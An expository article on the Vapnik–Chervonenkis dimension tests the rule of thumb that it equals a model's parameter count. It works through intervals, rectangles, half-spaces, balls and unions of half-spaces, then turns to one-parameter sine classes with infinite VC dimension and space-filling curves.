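# VC dimension and the number of parameters: when one measures the other

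## VC dimension and the claim that it counts parameters

The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, measures how flexible a family of yes/no classifiers is. It is the size of the largest set of points that the family can label in every possible way. It is named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, two Soviet mathematicians who began to develop the theory in the 1960s. VC dimension is now a standard tool of statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of when a rule fitted to examples will also work on new cases.

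Students usually learn VC dimension along with a shortcut, which is that a model's VC dimension equals, or nearly equals, its number of adjustable parameters. The shortcut works for the first few examples in almost any course. For other model classes it is off by a little, and for some it is off by an infinite amount. We need exact definitions to find out where it works, partly because it combines several claims, some of which are much better supported than others.

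### Shattering, on three small classes

A classifier here is a function that takes a point and returns 0 or 1. A model has W parameters, which are real numbers that a person or a training procedure can set to choose a classifier. The hypothesis class is the set of all classifiers the model can produce as its parameters vary. The simplest useful case is a threshold on the real line, where the classifier returns 1 if x is less than a, and 0 otherwise. This model has one parameter, a, and its hypothesis class is infinite because a can be any real number.

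A labelling of a set of m points gives each point a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^m labellings. A class shatters the set if it produces all of them. The VC dimension of the class is the size of the largest set it shatters, or infinity if there is no largest.

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014), a widely used textbook, starts with thresholds, which label points below a as 1 and all others as 0. The class shatters any single point c, since setting a to c + 1 labels it 1 and setting a to c − 1 labels it 0. It cannot shatter any two points, because a threshold that labels the left point 0 also labels the right point 0, so no threshold can produce the labelling (0, 1). Thresholds therefore have VC dimension 1.

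An interval classifier has two parameters, its endpoints, and returns 1 for points between them and 0 for points outside. Intervals can label the points 1 and 2 in all four ways: the interval from 0 to 3 contains both, 0 to 1.5 contains only the first, 1.5 to 3 only the second, and 5 to 6 neither. No interval gives three points, in increasing order, the labels (1, 0, 1), because an interval that contains the outer two also contains the middle one. The VC dimension is therefore 2, the same as the number of parameters.

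Axis-aligned rectangles in the plane have four parameters, one for the position of each side. They can label the points (0, 1), (0, −1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in all 16 ways. If each side is at distance either 0.5 or 1.5 from the origin, the position of the top side determines whether the top point is inside, and the same holds for the other three sides and their points, so each point can be included or excluded independently. No set of five points can be labelled in every way. Any five points include a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point, and choosing one of each leaves at least one point over. A rectangle that contains the chosen points must also contain the leftover point, so it can't label the chosen points 1 and the leftover point 0. The VC dimension is therefore 4. The same argument in n dimensions, with points at the centres of the faces of a cube, gives 2n, which is again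 the number of parameters.

A class has VC dimension at least d if it shatters one set of d points, though beginners often think it must shatter every such set. Axis-aligned rectangles have VC dimension 4 because they shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they do not shatter the corners of an upright square, since any rectangle that contains two opposite corners also contains the other two. Sutherland (2025) points out in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension* that one shattered set is enough for a lower bound. The upper bound takes more work, because showing that the VC dimension is at most d requires showing that the class shatters no set of d + 1 points. Larger sets need no separate check, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all its subsets. A VC dimension of 4 therefore means that the model can fit every labeling of some set of four points, but it does not guarantee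 that the model can do so for any given four data points.

### The growth function and the Sauer–Shelah lemma

For each m, the growth function of a class is the largest number of different labellings that the class produces on any m points. The VC dimension is the largest m at which the growth function equals 2^m. The growth function also covers larger m, where the class can no longer produce every labelling. Thresholds give m + 1 labellings, one for each gap between or around the points where the threshold can fall. Intervals give m(m + 1)/2 + 1, one for each run of consecutive points and one for when the interval contains none of them.

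One might expect a class that narrowly misses some labelling of five points to go on producing nearly all the labellings of fifty. It cannot. The Sauer–Shelah lemma states that if a class has VC dimension d, then for every m its growth function is at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d),

where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i points out of m. Once m is at least d (and d at least 1), this sum is at most (em/d)^d, with e ≈ 2.718, which is a polynomial in m of degree d. Rectangles have d = 4, so on 20 points they produce at most 6,196 labellings out of 1,048,576. For thresholds and intervals the sum is exactly the growth function, so nobody can improve the lemma in general.

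Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971), in *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities*, proved the same dichotomy with a slightly weaker exponent. The growth function is either 2^m for every m or at most m^n + 1, where n is the first size at which it falls short of 2^m. It therefore cannot grow at an intermediate rate such as 1.5^m.

The proof uses a stronger fact, which Sutherland credits to Pajor. On any finite set of points, a class produces no more labellings than the number of subsets it shatters, counting the empty subset. If some classifiers in the class label a point x 1 and others label it 0, the class splits into two halves by that label. Each half produces fewer labellings than the whole, so by induction each half shatters at least as many subsets as it produces labellings. None of those subsets contains x, because the label of x is fixed within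 each half. If both halves shatter the same subset T, then T is counted twice, but the whole class also shatters T together with x, which has not been counted. The whole class therefore shatters at least as many subsets as it produces labellings. Since it shatters nothing larger than d, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets of size at most d, which is the sum above.

### Why learning theory cares

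Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, proved that a class of classifiers is learnable in the distribution-free sense exactly when its VC dimension is finite, given a mild technical condition and leaving aside a few trivial classes. The learner sees m points drawn independently from an unknown distribution and labelled by an unknown target classifier from the class. It must return a classifier that, with probability at least 1 − δ, has error at most ε, where error is the probability of disagreeing with the target on a fresh point from the same distribution. The class is learnable if some sample size, depending only on ε and δ, is enough for every target and every distribution. To see why the VC dimension must be finite, suppose the class shatters a set of 2m points and the learner sees m of them. Every labelling of the unseen points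 is still compatible with some classifier in the class, so the labels already seen carry no information about the rest. If the VC dimension is infinite, such a set exists for every m.

When the VC dimension is a finite d, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d. Blumer and colleagues showed that a learner who returns any classifier in the class that agrees with the sample needs at most the larger of (4/ε)·log₂(2/δ) and (8d/ε)·log₂(13/ε) examples. Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues proved in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* that every learner needs on the order of (1/ε)·ln(1/δ) + d/ε. Both bounds are linear in d, and they differ by a constant factor and a factor of about ln(1/ε). The constants in the upper bound can be loose. For rectangles in the plane, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the general formula gives 2,248 examples, while Blumer and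 colleagues showed by direct analysis that 176 are enough for a learner who returns the smallest rectangle around the positive examples. If no classifier in the class is perfect, and the learner only has to come within ε of the best one, the d/ε in these bounds becomes d/ε².

A shortcut for computing the VC dimension d would be useful because finding d for a complicated class can require original research, while counting parameters is easy.

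### The rule of thumb as people teach it

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David find VC dimensions of 1, 2 and 4 for classes with one, two and four parameters. They remark that the VC dimension "happened to equal the number of parameters" and that this is often but not always so. In an exercise in the same chapter, they write that the VC dimension often "equals (or can be bounded above by)" the parameter count. The University of Washington's *Theory Homework 2*, from spring 2026, includes the same exercise in the same words. Both the chapter and the homework use a family of sine waves with one parameter and infinite VC dimension as the counterexample.

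Ng writes in *CS229 Lecture notes* that, for "most" hypothesis classes with a "reasonable" parameterization, the VC dimension is "roughly linear in the number of parameters" (the quotation marks around "most" and "reasonable" are Ng's). Lecture notes from UC Irvine give several examples in which the VC dimension matches the number of parameters. They say that this does not hold in general, but that "heuristically, and 'approximately', this is often true".

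These formulations give slightly different rules. Equality is stronger than an upper bound, and "roughly linear" allows a constant factor of 1 or 50. None of the formulations includes a condition that a reader could check on a new class. That omission is fair in advice to students, but it is harder to defend when somebody quotes the rule as a fact about a particular model.

There are still decent reasons to believe something like this claim. The diamond of four points is the most vivid example, because each parameter controls the label of exactly one point, so each added parameter adds a point. Blumer and colleagues give another example: unions of up to s intervals on the line have 2s endpoints and VC dimension 2s, so each extra interval adds two parameters and two points. Convex sets, which slides from Georgia Tech list as having as many parameters as you want, have infinite VC dimension.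 This is because you can put any number of points on a circle and choose any of them, and the polygon with the chosen points as corners leaves all the others outside.

A counting argument goes deeper than the examples. Suppose the domain has only n points, so that the class is finite. Shattering d points takes at least 2^d different classifiers, so d is at most log₂ of the size of the class. The Sauer–Shelah lemma gives a bound in the other direction, and together they read

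d ≤ log₂(size of the class) ≤ d·log₂(en/d).

The middle quantity is the number of bits it takes to name one classifier in the class. It is therefore a theorem that VC dimension and description length in bits agree up to a logarithmic factor. Another of the UC Irvine lectures adds a heuristic, that the VC dimension should also be about the number of parameters. Whether the heuristic is sound depends on how many bits of choice each parameter supplies. Ng argues that computers commonly store a parameter in 64 bits, so a model with W parameters has at most 2^(64W) classifiers and a VC dimension of at most 64W. Ng calls this argument "not entirely satisfying", since it rests on the number format. The bound is also loose, at 64 times the heuristic's estimate, and the argument gives no bound for true real numbers, because they have unlimited digits. A parameter can also supply no bits, if changing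 it never changes the classifier.

### Three claims inside the rule

It helps to take the rule apart.

- The upper claim: VC dimension is at most about W.
- The lower claim: VC dimension is at least about W.
- The need claim: a task that demands VC dimension N needs about N parameters.

The upper and lower claims can fail separately. The sine waves break the upper claim and leave the lower one untouched, and parameters that do nothing have the opposite effect. The two claims also do different work. Ng concludes from the rule that a model with twice as many parameters will usually need about twice as many training examples. The upper claim is what makes that many examples sufficient. To argue that a much smaller number would not do, one needs the lower claim, and a person who has good evidence for one of them has no right to the other. (Whether sample sizes in practice follow either number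 is a further question, and often they do not.)

The number of parameters a model has and the number a task needs are separate quantities. A network with ten million parameters may end up deciding whether a temperature lies within a certain range, a task that needs only two. A lower bound relating VC dimension to parameter count, even where it holds, concerns only the model.

For some tasks, the need claim follows from the upper claim. A device that must be able to store any pattern of yes/no answers to N fixed questions needs a hypothesis class that shatters those questions. If every available model has VC dimension at most W, then W must be at least N. A model that violates the upper claim may be able to do the same task with fewer parameters. Most tasks, however, have a single target function, and a class containing only one function has VC dimension 0, because it cannot give even one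 point both labels. Such a task has no VC dimension of its own, so anyone who says that it "demands" a VC dimension of N has to explain where the N came from.

All three claims share the difficulty that W depends on how the hypothesis class is written down, while VC dimension depends only on which classifiers are in it. Ng illustrates this with linear classifiers in n dimensions, which return 1 when θ₀ + θ₁x₁ + … + θₙxₙ is at least 0. That formula has n + 1 parameters. Replacing each θᵢ with uᵢ² − vᵢ² gives a formula with 2n + 2. Every real number is a difference of two squares, so both formulas describe the same set of classifiers, and the VC dimension is unchanged.

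Counting only the fewest real parameters needed to describe a class does not fix the claim, because any finite number of real parameters can be encoded as one. For example, interleaving the digits of two real numbers combines them into one, so a single real parameter can describe all the intervals on a line, a class with VC dimension 2. The minimum count is therefore at most 1 for every class with finitely many real parameters, whatever its VC dimension.

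In the Caltech slides *LFD Lecture 7*, Abu-Mostafa instead says that VC dimension measures the "effective" number of parameters. This helps in thinking about redundant parameters, but if VC dimension defines the effective count, the two are equal by definition and neither can be used to compute the other. To avoid this circularity, one has to count the parameters in a given formula and restrict how they may enter it. Ng's word "reasonable" stands in for that restriction, which a theorem has to state explicitly.

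## Classes where the two numbers agree, and small departures from agreement

The simplest restriction on how parameters enter a model is to allow them only as coefficients. The model multiplies each of several fixed functions of x by its own parameter, adds the results and returns 1 when the total is at least 0. For these models the rule of thumb is a theorem, and the VC dimension exactly equals the number of parameters. Half-spaces are the standard example.

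### Half-spaces and Radon's theorem

A half-space in R^d, the space of points with d real coordinates, is everything on one side of a flat boundary. In the plane, the boundary is a line. The classifier returns 1 when w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b is at least 0. This formula has d + 1 parameters, and the VC dimension of the class is also d + 1.

For the lower bound, we need one set of d + 1 points that half-spaces shatter. We can use the origin and the d unit vectors eᵢ, each with a 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Kakade's *Growth Functions and the VC dimension* gives explicit parameters for any labelling. Let s₀ be +1 if the origin's label is 1 and −1 if it is 0, and define s₁, …, s_d in the same way for the unit vectors. The parameters are b = s₀ and wᵢ = sᵢ − s₀. The sum equals s₀ at the origin and wᵢ + b = sᵢ at eᵢ, so every point gets the correct label.

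The convex hull of a group of points is the set of all their weighted averages. The proof of the upper bound uses Radon's theorem, by which any d + 2 points in R^d can be split into two groups whose convex hulls intersect. For example, given four points in the plane, either one lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or the four form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross.

The proof is a short argument in linear algebra, and Karlin (2017) gives a version in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*. Requiring that the numbers λ₁, …, λ_{d+2} add up to 0 and that the sum of the λᵢxᵢ is also 0 gives d + 1 linear equations in d + 2 unknowns, so there is a solution in which the λᵢ are not all zero. Since they add up to 0, some are positive and some are negative. Moving the negative terms of the second sum to the other side and dividing by the total of the positive λᵢ shows that a weighted average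 of the points with positive λᵢ equals a weighted average of the points with negative λᵢ. Both hulls therefore contain this common point z.

If a half-space labeled the positive group 1 and the negative group 0, its deciding function w·x + b would be at least 0 on the positive group, hence also at z, and below 0 on the negative group, hence also at z. This is impossible, so half-spaces never shatter d + 2 points. Radon's theorem also follows from this bound, because a hyperplane can separate any two finite groups whose hulls do not overlap. For this reason Kupavskii (2020), in *The VC-dimension of k-vertex d-polytopes*, calls the value d + 1 essentially equivalent to Radon's theorem.

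### The vector-space theorem

Richard Dudley published the general result in 1979. Suppose the deciding functions are all the linear combinations c₁g₁ + … + c_kg_k of k fixed functions, none of which is a linear combination of the others, so that they form a vector space of dimension k. If each classifier returns 1 wherever its deciding function is at least 0, the VC dimension is exactly k.

To show that the VC dimension is at most k, let x₁, …, x_{k+1} be any k + 1 points. The vectors (g(x₁), …, g(x_{k+1})), one for each deciding function g, form a subspace of R^{k+1} of dimension at most k. Some nonzero vector λ is therefore perpendicular to all of them, so λ₁g(x₁) + … + λ_{k+1}g(x_{k+1}) = 0 for every g. We can choose the sign of λ so that at least one entry is negative. No g can then give label 0 to the points where λᵢ is negative and label 1 to the rest, because every term of the sum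 would be at least 0 and at least one would be positive, so the sum could not be 0. For half-spaces, these λᵢ are the coefficients in the proof of Radon's theorem.

To show that the VC dimension is at least k, we choose k points one at a time. We first pick x₁ where some deciding function is not zero. The deciding functions that vanish at x₁ form a space of dimension k − 1. We then pick x₂ where some function in that smaller space is not zero, and continue. After k steps, only the zero function vanishes at all the chosen points, so different deciding functions have different lists of values there. These lists fill all of R^k, including every list of +1s and −1s, so the class shatters the k points.

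Half-spaces are the case where the fixed functions are 1, x₁, …, x_d. A polynomial of degree at most r in d variables is a combination of C(d + r, r) monomials, so polynomial classifiers of that degree have VC dimension C(d + r, r). This is 6 for quadratics in the plane, which use 1, x, y, x², xy and y², and 5,151 for quadratics in 100 variables. The theorem also covers a neural network in which one trains only the last layer, since the frozen layers supply the fixed functions.

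The number in the theorem is the dimension of the function space, which can be smaller than the number of coefficients in the formula. If the only inputs are the four points (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), then x² = x and y² = y at every input. Only four of the six monomials are then linearly independent, so the VC dimension of the quadratics drops from 6 to 4.

### Coefficients and degrees of freedom

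Even here, "the number of parameters" is ambiguous. Multiplying b and all the weights of a half-space by the same positive number leaves the half-space unchanged. One of the d + 1 numbers is therefore redundant, and the family has d degrees of freedom, meaning d independent directions in which one can smoothly change the classifier. For example, two numbers are enough to describe a half-plane, the angle of its boundary line and the line's signed distance from the origin. The VC dimension of half-planes is 3, which equals the number of parameters if we count three coefficients but exceeds it by one if we count the angle and distance. The same applies to the whole vector-space theorem, where k coefficients give k − 1 degrees of freedom, so quadratics in the plane have six coefficients and five degrees of freedom.

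The extra point comes from a choice between two signs, which a count of real parameters leaves out. To remove the redundancy, one can divide the formula by b. If b is positive, this gives w·x + 1 ≥ 0, which has d parameters but describes only half-spaces with the origin in their interior. Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) prove in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* that this restricted class has VC dimension d. Allowing w·x − 1 ≥ 0 as well brings the VC dimension back to d + 1.

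Sometimes an even smaller change raises the VC dimension by one. Half-spaces whose boundary passes through the origin have VC dimension d if all of them include their boundary, or if none do. Do and colleagues show that a class containing both kinds has VC dimension d + 1, a distinction they say textbooks generally miss. On the line, for example, the four half-spaces x ≥ 0, x ≤ 0, x > 0 and x < 0 give the points 0 and 1 all four labellings, although this class has no continuous parameter.

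### Balls

A ball in R^d has d + 1 parameters, its centre and its radius, and its VC dimension is d + 1. The lower bound again uses the origin and the unit vectors. For the upper bound, if two balls have centres c and c′ and radii r and r′, the |x|² terms cancel in the difference (|x − c|² − r²) − (|x − c′|² − r′²), leaving a linear function plus a constant. This difference is negative at points only in the first ball and positive at points only in the second, so a hyperplane separates these two sets of points. If balls could shatter d + 2 points, one ball would pick out exactly one of Radon's groups and another ball would pick out exactly the other. A hyperplane would then separate two groups whose hulls overlap, which is impossible.

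Do and colleagues note that people sometimes misquote this value as d + 2. The vector-space theorem gives d + 2 because the functions a|x|² + w·x + b form a space of that dimension, but that space also contains functions that are positive outside a ball. The class of balls and their complements has VC dimension d + 2, although it has no more real parameters than the class of balls alone.

A discrete choice, such as a sign or a side, could explain each surplus so far. Balls of fixed radius involve no such choice. Their only parameters are the d coordinates of the centre, yet their VC dimension is d + 1. The smallest case is the class of intervals of length 1 on the line, where the only parameter is the left end. Intervals starting at −0.25, −0.75, 0.25 and 5 give the points 0 and 0.5 all four labellings, so the class has VC dimension 2 with one parameter.

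Balls in d dimensions have d + 1 parameters whichever norm we use to measure distance, but their VC dimension depends on the norm. When distance is the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, Do and colleagues show that the VC dimension is at least about 5d/3 and at most of order d log d. For d ≥ 3, some other norms give balls of infinite VC dimension.

### Polygons, rotated rectangles and lines

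Blumer and colleagues found that the class of unions of k half-planes has VC dimension exactly 2k + 1. Each union has 3k coefficients and 2k degrees of freedom, so the VC dimension is one more than the number of degrees of freedom and, for k ≥ 2, less than the number of coefficients.

For the lower bound, place 2k + 1 points on a circle and choose any of them to label 1. The chosen points form runs of neighbours, separated by unchosen points. There are at most k runs, because k + 1 runs would need k + 1 gaps and so at least 2k + 2 points. Each run can be covered by a half-plane that contains none of the other points. For the upper bound, take any 2k + 2 points. If one of them lies in the convex hull of the others, label it 1 and the rest 0. Any half-plane that contains it also contains one of the others, so no union of half-planes produces this labelling. If none does, the points are the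 corners of a convex polygon, and we label them alternately 1 and 0. The corners inside a half-plane are always consecutive, so a half-plane that contains no corner labelled 0 contains at most one labelled 1. The labelling therefore needs k + 1 half-planes. Swapping the labels turns unions into intersections, so polygons with at most k sides also have VC dimension 2k + 1.

Rectangles that may be rotated have five parameters: two for the centre, two for the side lengths and one for the angle. Their VC dimension is 7, compared with 4 for axis-aligned rectangles, so adding the angle raises the VC dimension by 3.

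Rotated rectangles can shatter the seven corners of a regular heptagon. A side can cut off a run of neighbouring corners if its outward direction is less than 25.7° (half the angle between neighbouring corners) from the middle of the run. The four sides face in directions 90° apart, so a single rotation must work for every excluded run. Such a rotation always exists for two runs, because the angle between their middles is within 45° of a multiple of 90° and the two tolerances add up to 51.4°. Three runs can occur in only two patterns, apart from rotations of the heptagon. In the first, the excluded corners are at about 0°, 103° and 206°, and sides facing 13°, 103° and 193° remove them. In the second, they are at about 0°, 51°, 154° and 257°, and sides facing −19°, 71°, 161° and 251° remove one corner each. Rotated rectangles shatter no set of eight points, though proving that takes a longer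 case analysis.

Unions of lines drift further from the parameter count. A classifier in this class returns 1 only for points that lie exactly on one of k lines, and each line has two parameters. Eleftheriou, Papadopoulos and Westhead (2025), in *Exact VC-Dimensions of Certain Geometric Set Systems*, proved that the VC dimension is 5 for two lines and 9 for three. One line gives 2, so the surplus over the parameter count goes from 0 to 1 to 3. It depends entirely on special arrangements. If no three points lie on one line, k lines can cover at most 2k of them, and the class cannot shatter more than 2k such points. To cover five points with two lines, at least three of the points must be in a row. Eleftheriou and colleagues found that only two kinds of five-point arrangement work for two lines, and only five kinds of nine-point arrangement for three. (How many points a class can label in every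 way when nobody gets to arrange them is a separate question, which Cover's counting theorem addresses for half-spaces.)

### Unions of half-spaces in higher dimensions

The finite surpluses given exactly so far are all small. For unions of k half-spaces in R^d, which have dk degrees of freedom, the VC dimension can exceed that number by an arbitrarily large factor. Blumer and colleagues proved in 1989 that the VC dimension of this class is at most of order dk log k, but for almost thirty years nobody knew whether the logarithm was needed when d is 4 or more.

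The upper bound comes from counting labellings. By the Sauer–Shelah lemma, half-spaces produce at most (em/(d + 1))^{d+1} labellings of m points. The labels from k half-spaces determine the labels of their union, so unions of k half-spaces produce at most the k-th power of that number. Shattering m points requires 2^m labellings. Writing m = c(d + 1)k and taking roots gives 2^c ≤ eck, so c grows at most like log k. The same argument works for any class in place of half-spaces, with its VC dimension in place of d + 1.

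There were decent reasons to think the logarithm was an artefact of this proof. In the plane the true value is 2k + 1, and in R³ Dobkin and Gunopulos showed in 1995 that it is at most 4k. The growth exponent of these unions, which measures how fast the growth function rises, is at most dk. People easily confuse that exponent with the VC dimension. For example, *The VC Dimension of Metric Balls under Fréchet and Hausdorff Distances* (Driemel, Nusser and colleagues, 2019) gives the VC dimension of single half-spaces in R^d as d, which is their growth exponent, when it is d + 1. The paper also notes that the two quantities always agree up to a logarithmic factor, but the dispute was about whether such a factor was needed.

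Eisenstat and Angluin showed in 2007 that some classes with a VC dimension of 5 or more need the factor log k, and Eisenstat extended this to VC dimension 2 in 2009. But the 2007 proof used a random construction of abstract sets and left open whether classes as orderly as half-spaces could also need the factor.

Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa proved in *Optimal Bounds on the VC-dimension* (2018) that, for every d ≥ 4, unions of k half-spaces in R^d have VC dimension of order dk log k. For even d, their construction starts with boxes in d′ = d/2 dimensions.

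1. **Boxes and points.** The starting point is a lemma by Kupavskii, Mustafa and Pach. It supplies (d′ − 1)(n + 1)2^{n−2} boxes in R^{d′}, with sides parallel to the axes. Whichever of these boxes one wants to avoid, there are 2^{n−1} points that miss all of them and land in every other box. The logarithm enters here. With k = 2^{n−1} points, the number of boxes is (d′ − 1)(log₂k + 2)/2 times the number of points.

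2. **Swapping their roles.** Arrange for all coordinates to be positive. A box with sides [x₁, x₁′], …, [x_{d′}, x_{d′}′] becomes the single point (x₁, 1/x₁′, …, x_{d′}, 1/x_{d′}′) in R^d. A point q becomes the box with sides [0, q₁], [0, 1/q₁], …, [0, q_{d′}], [0, 1/q_{d′}]. The old point lies in the old box exactly when the new point lies in the new box, because qᵢ ≤ xᵢ′ is the same condition as 1/xᵢ′ ≤ 1/qᵢ. There are now many points in R^d, and for any subset of them, k boxes with a corner at the origin contain that subset and no other points.

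3. **From boxes to half-spaces.** Stretch each axis until successive coordinate values of the points differ by a factor of more than d. This does not change which points are in which boxes. Then replace the box [0, b₁] × … × [0, b_d] with the half-space x₁/b₁ + … + x_d/b_d ≤ d. For a point in the box every term is at most 1, so the point is in the half-space. For a point outside the box some term is greater than d, so the point is outside the half-space too. The k half-spaces therefore pick out the same subset as the k boxes.

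For odd d, one can use the construction for d − 1. The condition d ≥ 4 comes from the lemma, which requires d′ ≥ 2.

The surplus grows slowly. With 16 half-spaces in R⁴, the construction gives fewer than 64 points, so it does not reach dk. With 2²⁰ (about a million) half-spaces, it gives more than 10 million points, against about 4.2 million degrees of freedom. Still, the ratio of the VC dimension to dk has no upper limit as k grows. This contradicts "roughly linear in the number of parameters" for a reasonably parameterized class, although a logarithmic factor is a small departure.

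The same bound holds for intersections of k half-spaces, since the complement of a half-space is again a half-space. These intersections are the polytopes with at most k faces. A polytope can also be described by its vertices, and k vertices have dk coordinates. Kupavskii later showed that the class of polytopes with k vertices has VC dimension at most 8d²k log₂k, whereas the earlier bound grew like k^{d/2}. In another application, the inputs are hyperplanes in R^d, and the classifier returns 1 for those that cross a given simplex (the d-dimensional counterpart of a triangle). A simplex has d + 1 corners and therefore d(d + 1) coordinates. This number was also the best known lower bound on the VC dimension until Csikós, Kupavskii and Mustafa raised the bound to order d² log d, matching the known upper bound.

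*Tight Lower Bounds on the VC-dimension of Geometric Set Systems* (Csikós, Mustafa and Kupavskii, 2019) reports that several papers in learning theory assume the smaller bound, of order dk. Its 2018 preprint credits Olivier Bachem's doctoral thesis for this observation. Both versions name three constructions of coresets, which are small weighted samples that can stand in for a large dataset in clustering, by Feldman and Langberg (2011), by Balcan, Ehrlich and Liang (2013) and by Lucic, Bachem and Krause (2016). The stated coreset sizes depend on the VC dimension of k-fold intersections of half-spaces, and with the correct value they need an extra factor of log k. For 1,000 clusters, log₂k is about 10. The theorem invalidates the argument for the smaller sizes, but another argument might still show that coresets that small exist.

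## One real parameter with infinite VC dimension

The upper claim can fail by much more than a factor of log k. In the standard textbook counterexample, a classifier with one real parameter a returns 1 when sin(ax) is positive and 0 otherwise, where x is a real number and a sets the frequency of the wave. This class shatters arbitrarily large sets of points, so its VC dimension is infinite.

### Sine waves on powers of ten

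The points to shatter are 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, down to 10^−m. The labels + and − stand for a positive and a negative sine. The worked solutions in *Statistical Machine Learning (WS2025/26) Seminar*, from the Czech Technical University, give a frequency for every labelling. The frequency is π times the sum of 1 and a term 10^i for each point 10^−i that should get a −.

Suppose we want the labels +, −, + on the first three points. Only the second label is −, so the total is 1 + 100 and a = 101π.

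| x | ax | Position in the turn | Sign of sin(ax) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.1π | five whole turns and 0.1π | + |
| 0.01 | 1.01π | just past half a turn | − |
| 0.001 | 0.101π | early in the first half-turn | + |

The recipe works for any labelling because multiplying by x = 10^−j turns each term 10^i of the total into 10^(i−j). If i is greater than j, this is a positive power of 10, which is even, so after multiplication by π it adds only whole turns and doesn't affect the sine. If i equals j, the term is 1, which adds half a turn and flips the sign. The terms with i less than j, together with the starting 1, add up to between 0 and 1/9. Apart from whole turns, the angle is therefore between 0 and π/9 when the point should get a +, and between π and 10π/9 when it should get a −. The starting 1 keeps the angle from being an exact multiple of π, where the sine is zero. Without it, the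 example above would have a = 100π, and the sine at x = 0.1 would be sin(10π), which is zero when it should be positive.

This argument works for any m. The web page *Function classes with infinite VC-dimension* gives nearly the same proof and adds a second example, the nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest stored point. It fits any set of points because it stores them all, so the model grows with the data, whereas the sine family has one adjustable parameter however many points there are.

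The upper claim is therefore false for arbitrary formulas, and looser bounds such as 50W and 2^W fail for the same reason.

### Reading labels out of digits

Whole-number inputs and binary digits make the mechanism easier to see. The frequency in turns is a/2π, which we write in binary as 0.b₁b₂b₃…. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, and whole turns don't change a sine. At the inputs 1, 2, 4, 8, …, the angle is therefore 0.b₁b₂b₃… of a turn, then 0.b₂b₃b₄… of a turn, and so on. The sine is positive in the first half of a turn, where the leading digit is 0, and negative in the second half, where it is 1. (A final digit of 1 after the last label keeps the sine from being zero.) So the digits of a/2π are a list of labels, and x determines which digit decides the output. A real number has unlimited digits, so the list can be as long as we like.

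This works only if the product ax can grow without limit. In the powers-of-ten construction, a becomes enormous while the inputs stay small, whereas the powers of two use enormous inputs and keep a below 2π. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, cite the whole-number version as a warning, then prove a bound for two-layer sine networks whose inputs are whole numbers of limited size. They show that the Natarajan dimension, which extends VC dimension to more than two labels, is at most about the number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors that include the limit on the inputs.

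On whole numbers up to a million, the one-parameter family shatters the 20 points 1, 2, 4, …, 524,288, but it cannot shatter more than 40 points. Adding 2π to a does not change the label of any whole number, so we only need to consider frequencies from 0 to 2π. In that range, the sign at input x changes at 2x values of a. Over all the inputs this makes about 10^12 changes, too few to produce the 2^41 labellings needed to shatter 41 points.

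Yarotsky (2023), in *Structure of universal formulas*, states a much more general version. It covers any formula built from its inputs and parameters with ordinary arithmetic, exponentials, logarithms, sines and arcsines. If the argument of every sine stays within one bounded interval, the class defined by the formula has finite VC dimension. An elementary formula with infinite VC dimension therefore needs a sine, or a close relative such as a cosine, whose argument is unbounded.

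The same trick stores measurements as well as labels. Boué (2019), in *Real numbers, data science and chaos*, fits any dataset with the formula

f(x) = sin²(2^(xτ) · arcsin √α),

where x = 0, 1, 2, … numbers the data points, α is the only adjustable parameter and τ is the number of bits of accuracy for each point. In the simplest version of the method, one writes each value in binary to τ digits and joins them into one long number. Multiplying by 2^(xτ) and dropping the whole part brings the digits of value x to the front. The squared sine does the same job smoothly, because it repeats and so drops the whole part by itself. Boué chose values of α that draw animal shapes, play a recording of a voice saying "Hello world" and produce small colour images of 3,072 numbers each.

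To fit 1,000 data points at 8 bits each, α needs about 8,000 binary digits, or 2,400 decimal digits. Boué expects such a fit not to generalise, because α contains the data without compression, and the paper demonstrates this failure on a time series.

### Why a continuous encoding is no protection

Interleaving digits can merge two real parameters, such as the endpoints of an interval, into one. But codes that are close together can decode to pairs that are far apart. For example, 0.0999 decodes to (0.09, 0.99) and 0.1000 to (0.10, 0.00). One might therefore hope to save the upper claim by requiring the classifier's parameters to depend continuously on the single number.

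Zhang (2026), in *Sharp Approximation Rates for Neural Networks with Affine Latent Parameterizations*, explains why this fails. The paper is about methods that generate all the parameters of a large network from a short list of adjustable numbers. If any map from the short list to the full list is allowed, one adjustable number can produce every setting of the parameters, because the real line has as many points as a space of any finite dimension. One number is still enough if the map must be continuous, since a continuous curve can pass through every point of a square or cube. Such space-filling curves go back to Giuseppe Peano. Joining curves that fill larger and larger cubes gives a single continuous curve through every possible setting of the parameters.

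David Hilbert's version of the curve shows how this is possible. His construction divides a time interval into quarters and a square into four smaller squares. The curve spends one quarter of the time in each small square, always moving to an adjacent one. The construction then repeats this inside each small square, forever. After n rounds, two moments less than 4^−n apart belong to the same small square or to adjacent ones, and these squares have side 2^−n. Nearby moments therefore give nearby points, so the limiting curve is continuous, and it reaches every point of the square.

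A stronger condition does rule these curves out. A curve is called Lipschitz if it has a speed limit s, so that in time t it never gets further than st from where it was. If we cut one unit of time into N equal pieces, such a curve stays inside a disc of radius s/N during each piece. The N discs have a total area of πs²/N, which shrinks to zero as N grows, so the curve cannot fill a square.

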